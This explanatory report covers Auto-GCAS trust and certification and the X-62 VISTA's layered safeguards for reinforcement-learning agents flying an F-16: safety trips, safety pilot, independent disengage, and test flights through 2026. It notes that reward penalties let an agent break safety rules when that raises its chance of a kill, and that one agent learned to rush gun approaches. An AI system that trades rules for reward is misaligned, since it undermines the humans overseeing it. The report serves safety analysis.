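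For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots. In the first year, they found that pilots generally liked the system and trusted it about as much as they should, and many kept a healthy skepticism. News of lives saved increased their trust, and faults damaged it less when pilots blamed the hardware. The researchers were surprised that activations didn't harm pilots' reputations, since one might expect a fighter pilot to be embarrassed by needing a rescue.

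Ho and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly, which Lyons and colleagues had already worried about. The arrowheads show how close the jet is to an automatic recovery, so a pilot in a dogfight could use them as a gauge and go lower than he otherwise would. Auto-GCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would fly as they did before they had it. A pilot who relies on it to end a dive gives up his own safety margin, and he may not get a recovery if a sensor fails on the way down.

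Distrust and overtrust therefore need different remedies. Fewer false alarms and a visible countdown make pilots more willing to leave the system on, but the countdown also gives them a way to misuse the system. Training can help by showing pilots when Auto-GCAS will not act and how well it works when it does.

### What the Air Force approved

The Air Force decides for itself whether its aircraft are fit to fly, so the F-16 system did not need approval from a civil regulator. The Air Force could weigh the risk of a bad recovery against the pilots and jets it expected to save across its own fleet. After the 2010 tests, AFRL passed its work to the program offices for the F-16, F-22 and F-35. Each office decided what to install on its own aircraft, which is how the F-22 got a different trigger.

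The approved version of Auto-GCAS is a fixed function, so the same inputs produce the same command every time. It doesn't learn from flying, and its behavior changes only when engineers install new software. LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested Auto-GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, stress that its behaviors are "fully understandable and bound by clear rules." Engineers can test each rule separately and then together.

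That makes approval easier, but it is still difficult. LeClair and colleagues doubt that flight and simulator tests alone could reveal how often such a system fails, and they recommend very large numbers of randomly varied simulations. They also say some nuisance activations are to be expected on military aircraft, a more modest standard than the developers' goal of a "nuisance-free" system.

### What a civil regulator would ask

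The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been funding research on Auto-GCAS for small private aircraft. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26 percent of fatal accidents in general aviation, which covers most private flying. They put this at about 110 preventable deaths a year.

Civil certification links how bad a failure would be to how often it may happen. For the smallest class of aircraft, a "hazardous" failure has to be rarer than one in 100,000 flight hours. For the largest class covered by the same rules, the limit is one in 10 million. This method assumes that the flight is normal until the equipment fails. Auto-GCAS acts when the flight is already close to disaster, so LeClair and colleagues argue that the FAA should also count the crashes it prevents. They borrow a measure from the systems that keep airliners from colliding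 in midair:

risk ratio = (N + U + I) / C

C is the number of collisions expected without Auto-GCAS. N is the number the system isn't designed to prevent, U is the number it tries but fails to prevent, and I is the number it causes. The ratio (N + U + I)/C is below 1 if there are fewer collisions with the system than without it. For example, if 100 collisions are expected without the system, 10 fall outside its design, 5 recoveries fail and it causes 1 new crash, the ratio is 0.16.

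A low ratio isn't enough on its own, because the people killed in the new crash might have been in no danger. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes led regulators to look harder at safety systems that create danger. They propose much stricter limits for causing a collision risk than for failing to remove one:

| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Unneeded activation in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
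| Unneeded activation while flying continuously at the minimum clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Failure of the system to do its job when needed | 1 in 1,000 |
| False activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
| False activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 |

The design for light aircraft also limits what a faulty Auto-GCAS could do. The system would send its commands through an autopilot that the FAA has already certified. That autopilot would keep maneuvers within its usual limits, and the pilot could disconnect it. Such autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, which would be far too little for the F-16's single recovery maneuver, but a light aircraft flies slower and can turn away from a hill as well as climb over it.

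### Tests on small aircraft

LeClair and colleagues tested this arrangement in 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours, using NASA's collision avoidance software with a commercial autopilot and autothrottle. The aircraft avoided the ground when crews re-created real accidents, and the software rarely activated unnecessarily, even at 500 feet. The team also found critical deficiencies in the software.

The flights were a demonstration and were far too short to test the proposed limits. If an event never occurs in T hours, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/T per hour, at 95 percent confidence. For 61.3 hours, that is about one event every 20 hours. It would take about 3,000 hours without an event to support the limit of one event per 1,000 hours, and about 300,000 hours to support the strictest limit in the table.

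Hook and colleagues got around this by running another version of NASA's software on recorded flights. They used position signals that Cessna 172s had broadcast near Van Nuys airport in California from January to April 2021, which gave them 8,241 flight segments totaling 3,377 hours. The software would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, and at least once in 34 percent of the segments.

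Most of these activations happened close to runways, often while pilots were practicing repeated landings, so they can't be compared directly with the proposed limit for cruise. Some came from errors in the position data. The data arrived at most once a second and didn't include bank angle, so the researchers had to estimate it without knowing the wind. A few activations were justified, for example when a pilot practiced an emergency landing away from any runway. But an automatic climb just before touchdown could be dangerous.

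Protection rates in the simulated emergencies were high but varied with the maneuver. Climbing right turns worked in 98.8 percent of cases and climbing left turns in 96.6 percent, which fits a separate finding that the software predicted left turns less accurately. Many of the failures started near stalling speed in steep mountains. Most recoveries cleared the ground by a wide margin, which suggests that engineers could make the system trigger later with little loss of protection.

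The software already ignores threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March 2021 data, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the rest were just outside the rectangles, so Hook and colleagues suggest ignoring threats anywhere within a set distance of a runway. That would spare pilots many more interruptions, but it would also remove protection from more of the approach to landing, the phase in which Dubois died.

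## What protects the X-62 when a learned agent is flying?

A learned agent on the X-62 can't move the control surfaces directly. Its commands pass through several layers of software to the F-16's own flight control computer, and either the automatic safety trips or the safety pilot can make that computer stop accepting them at any moment. The trips monitor only the aircraft itself, so people and flight rules have to keep it away from the ground, other jets and restricted airspace.

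### From the agent to the control surfaces

Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that agents in DARPA's ACE program received their opponent's position and motion directly, as a list of perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, so they did not have to find it with radar or a camera. They commanded the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would. Search cites earlier work suggesting that an agent would probably fail if it moved the control surfaces directly. The F-16 airframe is unstable, which makes it more agile but means a computer has to correct its attitude constantly.

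According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the agents can't fly the X-62 without ADOM, a software framework from the laboratory. The laboratory's team wrote training rules and safety protocols into the software.

The agent's commands then go to SACS, Lockheed Martin's link to the flight controls, which also sends back information about the aircraft's state. The conversion from load factor to pitch rate described earlier comes from Singletary and colleagues' 2024 flights with a human pilot and a safety filter. In those flights, roll-rate commands went straight to the next layer. The conversions may differ for a learned agent that commands the stick.

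The next layer is the VSS, which works out how to move the control surfaces so that the X-62 responds like the aircraft it is imitating. In the December 2022 flights, the X-62, itself an F-16, was imitating another F-16, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The VSS has almost full authority over the jet. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) lists the horizontal stabilizers, ailerons, rudder, trailing-edge flaps and engine thrust among the things the VSS commands.

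The agent's commands pass last through the F-16's digital flight control computer. A diagram in *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing on the aircraft as a testbed, shows the VSS sending five actuator commands to this computer. The same computer contains the pilot's disengage function, a set of automatic monitors and the F-16's normal control laws. The X-62 therefore has two flight control systems working in parallel, the experimental one that the agent flies through and the original, which is there to take over.

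### What the 2022 upgrade changed

| Part | What it does | In the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| SACS | Connects an agent's software to the flight controls | Added |
| Model Following Algorithm | Makes the X-62 imitate another aircraft | Added |
| VSS | Runs experimental controls and commands the surfaces | Replaced |
| F-16 flight control computer | Flies the jet when the VSS is off | Kept |
| Safety trips | Disconnect the VSS at preset limits | Kept |

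The new, third-generation VSS first flew on September 20, 2022, less than three months before the first learned agents flew. Calspan stresses in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) that the VSS works alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the upgrade also left the safety trips unchanged.

Edwards AFB's *X62A Vista* describes an upgrade that would fully replace the VSS. Engineers may have been able to do this without touching the automatic monitors that switch the VSS off, because the 2001 diagram puts those monitors in the F-16's flight control computer. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) supports that location. It describes the monitor as quadruple-redundant, and at the time the F-16's own system had four sets of rate gyros, while the VSS had only two. However, the diagram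 is two decades older than the upgrade, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the trips in their hazard analysis as part of the VSS. The VSS also had a cockpit menu page for safety trips, so part of the trip system may have been in the VSS.

### What the trips monitor

The trips are older than any of the agents. *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996) reports on the first test project to use VISTA, in September 1995. The aircraft already had more than 100 automatic trips to protect it against excessive loads, sensor and computer failures, and structural vibration. The Air Current reports that the system now has more than 200 limits and that engineers proved it in the late 1990s. Engineers may have added trips after 1995, or the two sources may count them differently.

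Hobbs and colleagues give angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, airspeed, bank angle and roll rate as examples of what the VSS may monitor. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if that angle gets too high. Sideslip is the angle at which the air strikes the aircraft from one side, and it puts a sideways load on the tail.

Other limits apply to how far and how fast the control surfaces move. These can give an earlier warning, because a surface has to move before the aircraft responds. A controller that swings the elevator rapidly back and forth may reach a rate limit before the jet builds up a dangerous load.

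According to Thurling and Landers, the limits in 2001 with the VSS engaged included 16 degrees angle of attack, 440 knots, and load factors from −2.44 to +6.8 g. An F-16 can normally pull 9 g, so the positive limit left a buffer of 2.2 g. If the load increased by 4 g per second, as in an Auto-GCAS recovery, it would go from 6.8 to 9 g in about half a second. That is too little time to rely on a safety pilot noticing the problem and pressing a switch. Today's limits may be different, although The Air Current's report that the trips didn't change suggests they are similar.

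Tripping is a normal part of flying the aircraft and doesn't necessarily mean an accident was close. Before the 1995 tests, Kivioja and colleagues dropped six of their 18 proposed sets of simulated handling qualities because the six either tripped the system in flight or didn't match the handling they wanted. A trip interrupts the test, which gives researchers a reason to stay within the limits. Singletary and colleagues capped the load factor at 4 g in one of their tests partly to avoid trips.

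### From a trip to the safety pilot

Suppose an agent pulls into a turn so hard that the load factor reaches its limit.

1. The monitor detects the limit and disconnects the VSS. The agent can keep producing commands, but they no longer reach the control surfaces.
2. The F-16's normal control laws take over the surfaces.
3. The safety pilot flies the aircraft with the normal F-16 controls and recovers from whatever attitude the agent left it in.
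4. The crew decides whether to engage the experimental system again.

In the terms used earlier, this is latched switching, because the agent doesn't regain control automatically when the load factor drops.

Accounts differ on what happens just after the disconnection. The Air Current reports that the system stabilizes the aircraft and then transfers control to the safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues mention only a return to normal F-16 handling, with the safety pilot in control. In the 1995 tests, the safety pilot took control immediately after a trip, but those were landing approaches with little height to spare.

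These could describe the same process. The F-16's control laws always stabilize the aircraft. If nobody is moving the stick, they stop the roll and bring the load factor back toward 1 g, so a jet that trips in a hard turn would become steadier without a special recovery program. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that things still look as if they are "going bad initially, but then they slowly get better."

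His description would also fit a separate recovery routine, and neither account has enough detail to rule one out. Whether the X-62 has one matters most in a dive, where Auto-GCAS would level the wings and pull the nose up without a pilot but normal F-16 handling would not. If the X-62 has no separate routine, the safety pilot has to do both.

### What the safety pilot does

The safety pilot sits in the back. Thurling and Landers explain that the rear cockpit has all the primary aircraft controls, while the person in front has few responsibilities for flying the F-16. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat and the safety pilot sat behind him, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. Hobbs and colleagues put the safety pilot in front for their hypothetical test, partly so that he could keep the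 other aircraft in sight, but crews have not flown the X-62 that way.

Edwards AFB emphasizes that the safety pilots can disengage the agent independently. The agent can't block or delay this because, in the 2001 design, the disengage function is in the F-16's flight control computer, outside the software being tested. The Air Force says the pilots never had to use the disengage switch during the dogfights, but that doesn't rule out automatic trips, which require no pilot action.

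The safety pilot also has to notice dangers that the trips can't detect. If an agent flew straight and level toward a mountain, its load factor would be 1 g and its angle of attack, speed and roll rate could all be normal, so none of the trips on the published list would fire before impact. Two aircraft on a collision course could also both be well within their limits.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the trips monitor only particular quantities on the aircraft, while the safety pilot backs up a separate system for avoiding collisions and staying inside the test area. He also watches for conditions that become more dangerous the longer they last, such as flying in another jet's wake or losing sight of the other jet.

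### Altitude, separation and airspace

In a fighter exercise, "knock it off" is the call to stop maneuvering. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, gives two of the knock-it-off criteria for the X-62 flights: the jet had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. It doesn't say whether software or a person enforced them.

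The altitude floor gives the safety pilot time to recover the aircraft. Suppose the jet crosses it in a 50-degree dive at the 2001 speed limit of 440 knots, which is a true speed of about 500 knots at that height. Using the formula from the Auto-GCAS section, two seconds of rolling followed by a 5 g pull would take about 3,200 feet. If the floor is measured from sea level and the desert is at 2,300 feet, the pilot has about 4,500 feet, or seven seconds, to react. In a vertical dive the pilot doesn't need to roll first, but the pull alone takes about 5,000 feet, leaving roughly three seconds. Higher ground under the flight path would reduce both times.

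The separation rule allows much less time. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) gives a speed of 1,200 miles per hour for the closest nose-to-nose passes in the dogfights. If that was the jets' closing speed, they would cover 1,000 feet in less than 0.6 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until they were that close would be too late to prevent a collision, so he has to judge well beforehand whether the two paths will pass safely, and the other pilot has to fly predictably.

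In the first ACE flights, crews also avoided this problem by having the agents fight simulated adversaries with simulated weapons (DARPA, 2023). An agent that made a serious mistake against a simulated jet could not collide with it.

The hypothetical test that Hobbs and colleagues describe also has a test conductor in a control room on the ground, who watches data from the aircraft and can talk to the pilots. The control room, the other aircraft's pilot and the safety pilot can each stop the test, and the safety pilot has the final say on the safety of the flight. Hobbs and colleagues also assume daylight, clear weather and no unrelated traffic nearby. If another aircraft comes too close, the safety pilot takes control until it has gone.

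The agents also had to respect airspace boundaries, and Edwards AFB reports that they stayed inside the real ones during the December 2022 flights. Because staying inside was part of the agents' task, a mistake could take the aircraft out of its area without exceeding any of the published kinds of trip limit. The safety pilot and the control room would have to catch it.

### Was Auto-GCAS switched on?

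The Air Force, DARPA and the contractors don't say in their accounts of the flights whether Auto-GCAS or an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft was active. The fact that the X-62 is an F-16 isn't enough to conclude that either system was protecting it.

The X-62 could probably have carried a system like Auto-GCAS. Its flight control computer comes from the Block 40, one of the F-16 models on which the Air Force installed Auto-GCAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft also helped test an integrated system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft.

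But the software can be aboard without being able to take control. Hobbs and colleagues describe the 2015 Have Raider project, in which VISTA flew in formation under a conventional automatic controller. The aircraft carried the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, but the system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot was responsible for preventing a collision. The learned-agent flights may have used a similar arrangement, a fully active system or no such system.

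### Why new software can fly within hours

The X-62 teams have updated agents and flown them within hours. The design that allows this is much older than the agents. Bailey and Landers wrote in 1998 that crews could test experimental controls safely "without extensive software validation and verification" because the safety pilot could always take over. In 2001, Thurling and Landers said engineers could change the VSS and have it ready to fly in less than an hour.

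The VSS computers, which move the F-16's control surfaces, have been described as "NOT safety of flight critical," meaning that the aircraft's safety doesn't depend on their software being correct. If the software sends a bad command, the monitors or the safety pilot can disconnect it, and the F-16's normal control laws remain available. A new agent therefore doesn't need a new safety case.

The ACE team used this freedom heavily. The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. In one four-week period, the team changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million neural network parameters in each agent. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air.

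The Aviationist calls these lines "flight-critical," which seems to contradict the 2001 briefing. The two descriptions can both be right if the new software controls the flight but the aircraft can survive its failure. That would not hold for changes to the trips or to the F-16's normal control laws, which have to work when everything else has failed. Engineers therefore have to treat those parts more carefully than an agent.

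The teams still test each agent before it flies. Shield AI tries its agents in simulation, then connects them to real aircraft hardware on the ground. In early flights, pilots found that an agent closed in too fast when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI says the next flights were more precise and safer.

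The independent disconnection also helped make the agents' flights possible. According to Edwards AFB, machine learning had historically been off limits because it was high-risk and lacked independent control. The X-62 gave the Air Force that control without requiring it to prove that a neural network would always work correctly.

### Why Gray calls the tests "low risk"

Gray told The Air Current that all of these flight tests were "low risk," a formal flight-test category meaning that the risk is, in his words, "no greater than just normally flying an F-16." In the same interview, he called the agents "completely unproven robots," so the rating isn't a judgment that they are reliable.

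He reasons that an agent's mistake should lead to a disconnection instead of an accident, leaving an experienced pilot flying an ordinary F-16 with room to recover. The argument is strongest for mistakes that overstress the jet or make it lose control, because the trips have monitored those directly since long before learned agents flew the jet.

It is weaker for collisions, which depend more on the safety pilot's judgment and reaction time. Gray's comparison already includes some collision risk, because human pilots also practice dogfighting and sometimes hit each other. But a safety pilot watching an agent doesn't choose its next maneuver and may recognize its mistake later than he would his own. For a dogfight to be as safe as normal F-16 flying, the altitude and separation rules have to make up for that delay.

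## What have learned agents done aboard the X-62?

Since December 2022, learned agents have flown the X-62 in dogfights, long-range engagements, missile evasion and intercepts. They fought only simulated opponents until September 2023, when they began fighting a crewed F-16 that transmitted its position to them. In April 2026, an agent first used a sensor on the X-62 itself to intercept a real aircraft. The Air Force, DARPA and Lockheed Martin have announced these steps but have published few measurements and no win-loss record.

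| Flights | Task | Opponent | Source of target data | Number of flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Dogfights and engagements beyond visual range | Simulated aircraft | Simulation | 12 |
| September 2023 | Dogfights | Crewed F-16 | Data link from the F-16 | Two weeks of flying, within a total of 21 ACE flights |
| May 2, 2024 | Dogfights with the Air Force Secretary aboard | Crewed F-16 | Not stated, probably the data link | 1 |
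| Have Remy, announced February 2026 | Missile evasion | Missile, presumably simulated | Not stated | Not stated |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Intercepts | Crewed T-38 trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62 | 8 |

### The 2020 simulation contest

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest meant to attract developers to its ACE program. An agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other teams' agents and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot never hit the agent's aircraft. But the agent had advantages it would lack in a real fight. It had perfect information about both aircraft (Aviation Today, 2020), and it could ignore the training rules that Air Force pilots follow, such as staying at least 500 feet from the other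 jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the pilot followed those rules at first and survived longer in each round as he learned how the agent fought.

### How an agent qualifies to fly

Shield AI bought Heron in 2021 and later supplied agents for the X-62. Its case study is the fullest account of how one team prepared an agent, but it describes the company's own product and has more detail on goals than on results.

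Shield AI trains its agents in millions of simulated dogfights a day. An agent that always fights the same opponent can learn a trick that works only against that opponent, so Shield AI runs a league in which the best agents face increasingly capable adversaries. A trick stops earning reward once an opponent learns to counter it. Fighter pilots help set the training goals and check whether the resulting tactics make sense.

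Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight entry, which finished in the top four, had several policies that each specialized in one aspect of a fight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how the agent chose among them as the fight developed.

Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's program manager, told reporters that the ACE agents learned from billions of simulations rather than from records of human dogfights. They therefore had no examples of human caution to learn from. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rules against overloading and breaking the airplane, and that the team added them before the live dogfights. The team also trained the agents to avoid collisions and to fire only with a clear line of fire.

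A common way to teach such a rule is to subtract from the agent's reward each time it breaks it. Suppose a kill earns 1 point and a violation loses 0.5. The agent will score better on average by breaking the rule whenever that raises its chance of a kill by more than 50 percentage points. A larger penalty makes violations rarer but can also make the agent avoid fighting. Whatever its size, the penalty teaches the agent a preference and doesn't make violations impossible. Shield AI describes its goal as "near-zero" safety violations, which is one reason the X-62 still needs its safety trips and safety pilot.

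Before an agent could move from simulation and ground tests with aircraft hardware to the X-62, it had to meet numerical targets. Shield AI expected it to score a kill in more than 90 percent of offensive matches, which normally start with the agent behind its opponent, and to die in less than 10 percent of defensive matches. The company also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls, how efficiently it used g, and how accurately it fired the gun.

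The agents had to meet these conditions before they could fly, so the conditions don't show how the agents performed in the air. How hard they were to meet also depends on the opponent, because winning 90 percent of fights against a weak agent is easy. Shield AI doesn't give its agents' scores or say which opponents it tested them against.

Brandon Tseng, the company's president, claimed in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) that its fighter agent wins 99.9 percent of engagements. That figure almost certainly comes from simulation. It would take about 3,000 straight wins to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent loses no more than one fight in a thousand, and the X-62 had probably flown a few hundred fights at most.

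### December 2022: simulated opponents

ACE originally planned to try its agents on small-scale aircraft before a full-sized fighter. Hefron said going straight to the X-62 saved at least a year.

From December 1 to 16, 2022, agents flew the X-62 on 12 flights totaling more than 17 hours. AFRL's agents fought a single simulated adversary beyond visual range. The ACE agents dogfought simulated opponents flown by other software agents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four ACE teams that each flew different software: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The teams varied the starting positions, opponents and simulated weapons.

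Using a simulated opponent let the team test whether an agent trained in a simulator could control a real jet, without the added danger of a second aircraft nearby. The X-62 was under real loads in real air, while the computer could give the agent its opponent's exact position. Edwards AFB reports that crews sometimes completed tests for both programs within hours of each other.

Hefron reported no major problems but said the agents' behavior differed in some ways from the simulations. He didn't give details, and neither program published scores. The flights were the first to show that agents could fly a full-sized fighter through these maneuvers, but they didn't establish how well the agents fought.

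### September 2023: a crewed F-16

ACE returned to Edwards in April and September 2023. During two weeks in September, the X-62 flew against a human-piloted F-16. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the agents first flew defensively, to build confidence that they were safe, and then offensively. The agent began some of the fights at a disadvantage.

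In the last step, the jets flew at each other nose to nose. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Col. James Valpiani, then the Test Pilot School's commandant, described this as 1,200 miles per hour "of closure," so each jet was flying at roughly 600 miles per hour. Some press accounts mistake the closing speed for the X-62's own speed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says the X-62 flew at Mach 2.

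Most accounts put the total number of ACE flights from December 2022 through September 2023 at 21. Air & Space Forces Magazine says there were 21 before the dogfights began, which would make the total higher.

The team fitted both aircraft with pods so the F-16 could send its position and motion to the X-62 over a data link, Hefron explained in The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies up close*. A real enemy wouldn't supply this information. Hefron noted that the data still contained noise, so the agents' view was less perfect than in a simulator.

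Valpiani said the team wanted to isolate variables. If an agent makes a mistake despite having good data, engineers can rule out its sensing as the cause. Giving the agent good data is sensible for a safety test, but it gives the agent an advantage in a contest of skill. The F-16 pilot had to keep his opponent in view while turning hard, and pilots often lose dogfights because they lose sight of the other jet. The agent could track the F-16 in any direction as long as the data link worked.

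Hefron and Valpiani refused to say who won the dogfight. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials cited "national security reasons." Hefron said the dogfight was meant to show that agents could be tested safely in air combat, and that asking who won missed much of what the team had learned.

The team was more open about safety. The two pilots aboard the X-62 never had to take over during the dogfights. In a DARPA video, a speaker said the agents hadn't broken any of the training rules, which include the safety rules pilots follow in practice fights. This matters more than the lack of takeovers, because a safety pilot can let a small violation pass without disconnecting the agent. But DARPA didn't publish the flight data or say how close the agents came to breaking a rule.

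Valpiani defined trust in similar terms, asking whether an agent achieves the goal of the fight while following those rules. The pilots could switch versions of the same agent between fights, which let them compare two versions on the same flight against the same opponent.

ACE also studied whether pilots trust an agent enough to leave it alone. DARPA envisioned an agent handling the dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. A pilot who doesn't trust the agent may keep checking on it and neglect that work. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. DARPA planned to continue these tests aboard the X-62.

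In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes him as saying that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test," which he attributed to its faster reactions. He didn't say whether the fights had taken place in the air or in a simulator, where agents had been winning since 2020.

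### Kendall's flight, May 2024

Kendall flew in the X-62's front seat on May 2, 2024. The opponent was another F-16, whose pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience. At the start of each fight, Kendall pressed a button on his stick to give control to the agent. He described ten or a dozen of these fights, with three versions of the software. The U.S. Air Force says that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during several of them.

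An Associated Press reporter was allowed to watch. His account, the Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024), gives a speed of more than 550 miles per hour and a load factor of 5 g, below the 6.8 g limit in the 2001 briefing on VISTA. He also reports that the two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance published for 2023. Shield AI gives 1,000 feet as the minimum separation, so unless the reporter's figure is approximate, the jets either reached that limit or slightly broke it.

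Kendall later called it "roughly an even fight" and said the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) reports these remarks, the closest thing to a public result from a live dogfight. But they are only the impression of a passenger who supported the technology and was already planning a fleet of autonomous aircraft. He also didn't distinguish between the three versions.

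The Associated Press reported that some agents were already beating human pilots, but gave no figures. This and Kendall's account could both be true if one version was much better than another, or if the wins came against other pilots. About two dozen similar flights had taken place since September 2023, so the Air Force and DARPA had far more evidence than they released.

### How the flights differed from simulation

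An agent can perform poorly in flight because the simulator was inaccurate. The real jet may respond a little later than the simulated one, or the data about the opponent may be noisier. Training may also have rewarded behavior that pilots don't want, which a more accurate simulator wouldn't fix.

Valpiani said the team saw many deviations from the simulations even when the agents had excellent data about their opponent. Officials have not described these deviations, so we can't tell how large the first problem is.

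The best-documented difference is that Shield AI's agent made its gun approaches too fast, which looks more like the second problem. A jet that closes in too fast has less time to aim and may fly past its target, which can then turn and shoot at it. The jet also reaches the minimum separation sooner.

The pilots' remedy, a limit on closing speed that depends on distance, follows the same reasoning as the car approaching a wall. If v is the closing speed, d the distance to the other jet, s the minimum separation and a the rate at which the agent can reduce its closing speed, then

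v² ≤ 2a(d − s)

Suppose the minimum separation is 1,000 feet and the agent can reduce its closing speed at half a g. At 2,000 feet, it can safely close at up to about 180 feet per second, or 106 knots. At 1,250 feet, the limit is about 53 knots. Shield AI hasn't published the rule its engineers used, but any rule of this kind makes the agent close more slowly as it gets nearer.

Shield AI also gives no numbers for the improvement it reports after retraining. It presents the episode as a mismatch between simulation and reality, but an agent could learn to rush its gunshots even in a perfectly accurate simulator if its training didn't penalize close passes. The company says pilots noticed the problem and doesn't mention a safety trip.

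### Have Remy: evading a missile

On February 23, 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its own agent had flown the X-62 in a missile-evasion project called Have Remy. Working with Lockheed Martin, students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario, helped train the agent, tried it in an F-16 simulator and then flew with it. The Aviationist reports that Have Remy was the first time a Lockheed Martin AI system had direct control of the aircraft.

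According to the company, the agent trained for a matter of hours on billions of simulated missions, and the students flew it through more than 100 test points. A test point is one planned maneuver or condition. Crews can fly many in an hour, so the total doesn't show how many flights there were.

Lockheed Martin says the scenario called for maneuvers at the limits of the X-62's flight envelope. That would make it a harder test of the safety trips than a gentle intercept, but the company doesn't say whether any trips fired. Pilots also evade missiles by releasing flares or jamming radar, and it is unclear whether the agent could do either.

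The company's main claim is that the flights showed "robust sim-to-real transfer," meaning that what the agent had learned in simulation also worked in the air. The company doesn't report how often the agent escaped in flight or how that rate compared with its rate in simulation, and either figure would make the claim much easier to judge.

In Have Remy, the students tried software that could help supply this evidence by monitoring how closely an agent's behavior in flight matches its behavior in simulation. ACE officials had described the differences only in general terms. Engineers could use a running comparison to find the maneuvers that the simulator models poorly, and the software could alert a crew when an agent is flying in conditions where its test results are a poor guide.

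### HAVE HEAT: intercepts with a live sensor

In May 2025, Search, an Air Force test pilot, listed some limits of the X-62 flights up to then. The aircraft didn't use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents, and the ACE teams had to work with a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks. HAVE HEAT removed the sensor limit in April 2026.

For these flights, the X-62 carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that hangs beneath the aircraft and detects other aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a crewed T-38 jet trainer and sent the data to a Lockheed Martin agent, which steered the X-62 into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's Air Force account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that the agent used live infrared data but does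 not give the number of intercepts.

The company calls the intercepts successful but doesn't say how many the agent attempted, how close it had to get, or whether the T-38 tried to escape. Twenty-seven intercepts of a trainer flying a planned route would be good evidence that the sensor and the agent worked together, but much weaker evidence that the agent could catch an enemy aircraft.

Lockheed Martin describes HAVE HEAT as a move from "simulated target data" to a sensor on the aircraft. This leaves out the ACE dogfights, in which the target was real and sent its own data. Kohler, who is also the test wing's spokesman, instead said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that people locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, whereas the AI did this itself in HAVE HEAT. That is hard to reconcile with Hefron's account of the data link, unless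 Kohler meant that the crew chose which aircraft the agent should fight.

### What changes when the agent relies on a sensor

With a data link, an agent can turn in any direction and still receive its opponent's position. A sensor has a limited field of view, and the aircraft's own body can block part of it, so an agent that relies on one has to keep the target in view while maneuvering for position. The turn that would win the fight may also make the agent lose track of the target.

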